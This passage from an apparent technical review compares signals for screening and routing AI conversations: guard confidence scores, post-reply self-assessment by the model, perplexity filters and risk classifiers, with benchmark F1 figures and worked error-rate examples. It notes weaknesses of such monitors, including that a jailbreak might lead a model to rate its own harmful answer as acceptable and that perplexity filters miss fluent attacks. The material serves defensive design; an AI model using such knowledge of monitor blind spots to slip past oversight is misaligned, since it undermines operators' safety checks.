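| ToxicChat | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts and replies | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| HarmBench | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The learned router did better than entropy on all six test sets, with the smallest gaps on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench. Its average F1 was still only about 0.50. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which Lee and colleagues recalculated the results after correcting the small guard's input format.

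The comparison may be somewhat unfair to entropy, because Lee and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 bits. When they also applied temperature scaling, which divides the guard's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic, entropy's average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.26. Dividing by a constant does not change how the verdicts rank by uncertainty, so the whole drop must come from keeping the cut-off fixed. A cut-off chosen on labelled data might have narrowed the gap.

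Confidence is harder to use when a commercial guard returns only a verdict. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, using only the input and the verdict. They tested these models on 13 safety and security datasets, leaving each dataset out of training in turn.

Faulkner and colleagues used a baseline that assumed the guard was always right, which was true 58% to 69% of the time for the three guards they tested. A large language model given ten labelled examples improved on this baseline by 9 to 26 percentage points. A small network that used embeddings improved on it by 1 to 14 points, but found only 29% to 49% of the guards' mistakes. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with coarse, noisy versions that protect users' privacy, the results ranged from slightly worse than the baseline to 3 points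 better.

These scores could help a router decide when not to rely on a guard. In the best settings, operators could keep 38% to 52% of the guard's verdicts, with a 15% error rate among those kept, but would have to send the other 48% to 62% elsewhere. A 15% error rate would be too high for many safety decisions. The test sets also contained far more attacks than ordinary traffic does, so these figures would not apply directly to a real service.

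A guard's confidence in its verdict is therefore more useful for deciding how closely to check a prompt than for choosing a safety behaviour. Low confidence about whether a request is harmful may not indicate whether the user should get a clarifying question, crisis support or a more careful answer.

### The model's assessment of its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a method that uses the responding model's own assessment of a conversation. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

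These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not show how much real harm the method finds. An attack that both systems overlook is not counted as a miss. Because dangerous conversations are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags false alarms. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, the self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match. That would be too many false alarms for automatic refusals, but sending only the flagged conversations to the stronger classifier would reduce its work by almost 99%. Anthropic already uses a low-compute first check in this way with its trained classifiers.

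The self-assessment runs after the model has responded, so it can't choose the model that writes the first reply or turn that reply into a clarifying question. The operator could hold each reply until the assessment finished, but every user would then have to wait. The assessment can still send a conversation to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer, and it can change how the system handles the next message. For example, a more careful model could handle the rest of a conversation that shows signs of distress.

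A late assessment also has an advantage because it covers the whole exchange, including the model's own answer, which may reveal a danger that was hard to see in the request. But a jailbreak that gets a model to produce a harmful answer might also get it to rate that answer as acceptable. A separate classifier is less likely to make the same mistake, particularly if its training and input are different.

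### Choosing a signal for each job

The table lists the task each signal suits best. These pairings are judgements based on experiments with different datasets and goals, because no study has compared all these signals on the same prompts.

| Signal | What the builder needs | Job it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity in short windows | Ordinary traffic and a reference model | Finding unreadable attack strings | Misses fluent requests and flags some code and less common languages |
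| Distance from safe prompts | A clean, varied collection of safe prompts | Finding unfamiliar topics or formats for review | May recognise a text's source instead of its harm |
| Classifier for types of risk | Labelled examples of each risk | Choosing among known safeguards | Less accurate on new sources, and may have no category for a new danger |
| Classifier with user context | Labelled cases that include the context | Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse | Expensive labels and slower decisions |
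| Confidence in a guard's verdict | A guard model, and labels to learn when to escalate | Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check | Misses confident mistakes |
| Self-assessment after the reply | Access to the model that responded | Review, and the handling of later messages | Comes too late to shape the first reply |

A router could combine several of these methods. For example, it could check for unreadable strings, classify the risk using the earlier messages as context, send uncertain cases to a larger guard model, and assess the conversation again after the reply. Each step would need its own threshold, and the operator would have to measure the errors of the whole system, because one step can cancel the benefit of another.

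Likelihood could be one input to the trained classifier, which could learn how much weight to give it for different kinds of prompt, whereas a fixed perplexity threshold would treat them all alike. As a hypothetical example, suppose the other signals put the probability that a prompt contains an attack string at 10%, and a perplexity filter then raises an alarm. If the filter fires on 80% of attack strings and 2% of ordinary prose, and the prompt looks like prose, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack string by 40, which raises the probability to about 82%. But if the prompt looks like code, and the filter fires on 20% of ordinary code, the same alarm raises the probability to only about 31%.

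The best windowed score would probably be more useful to the classifier than the average for the whole prompt. The builder should also include the prompt's length, language and format as inputs, so that the classifier does not label a prompt dangerous just because its style is unusual. To test whether likelihood helps, the builder can train the classifier with and without it and compare the two versions' total errors, weighted by severity, on prompts from sources not used to train either one.

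Existing results suggest that the benefit of using likelihood will vary, since log-probabilities helped slightly in ScoutRoute but likelihood added little to embeddings in Kim and Yoon's image experiments. If likelihood makes no difference on held-out traffic, the builder can remove it and avoid a pass through the reference model.
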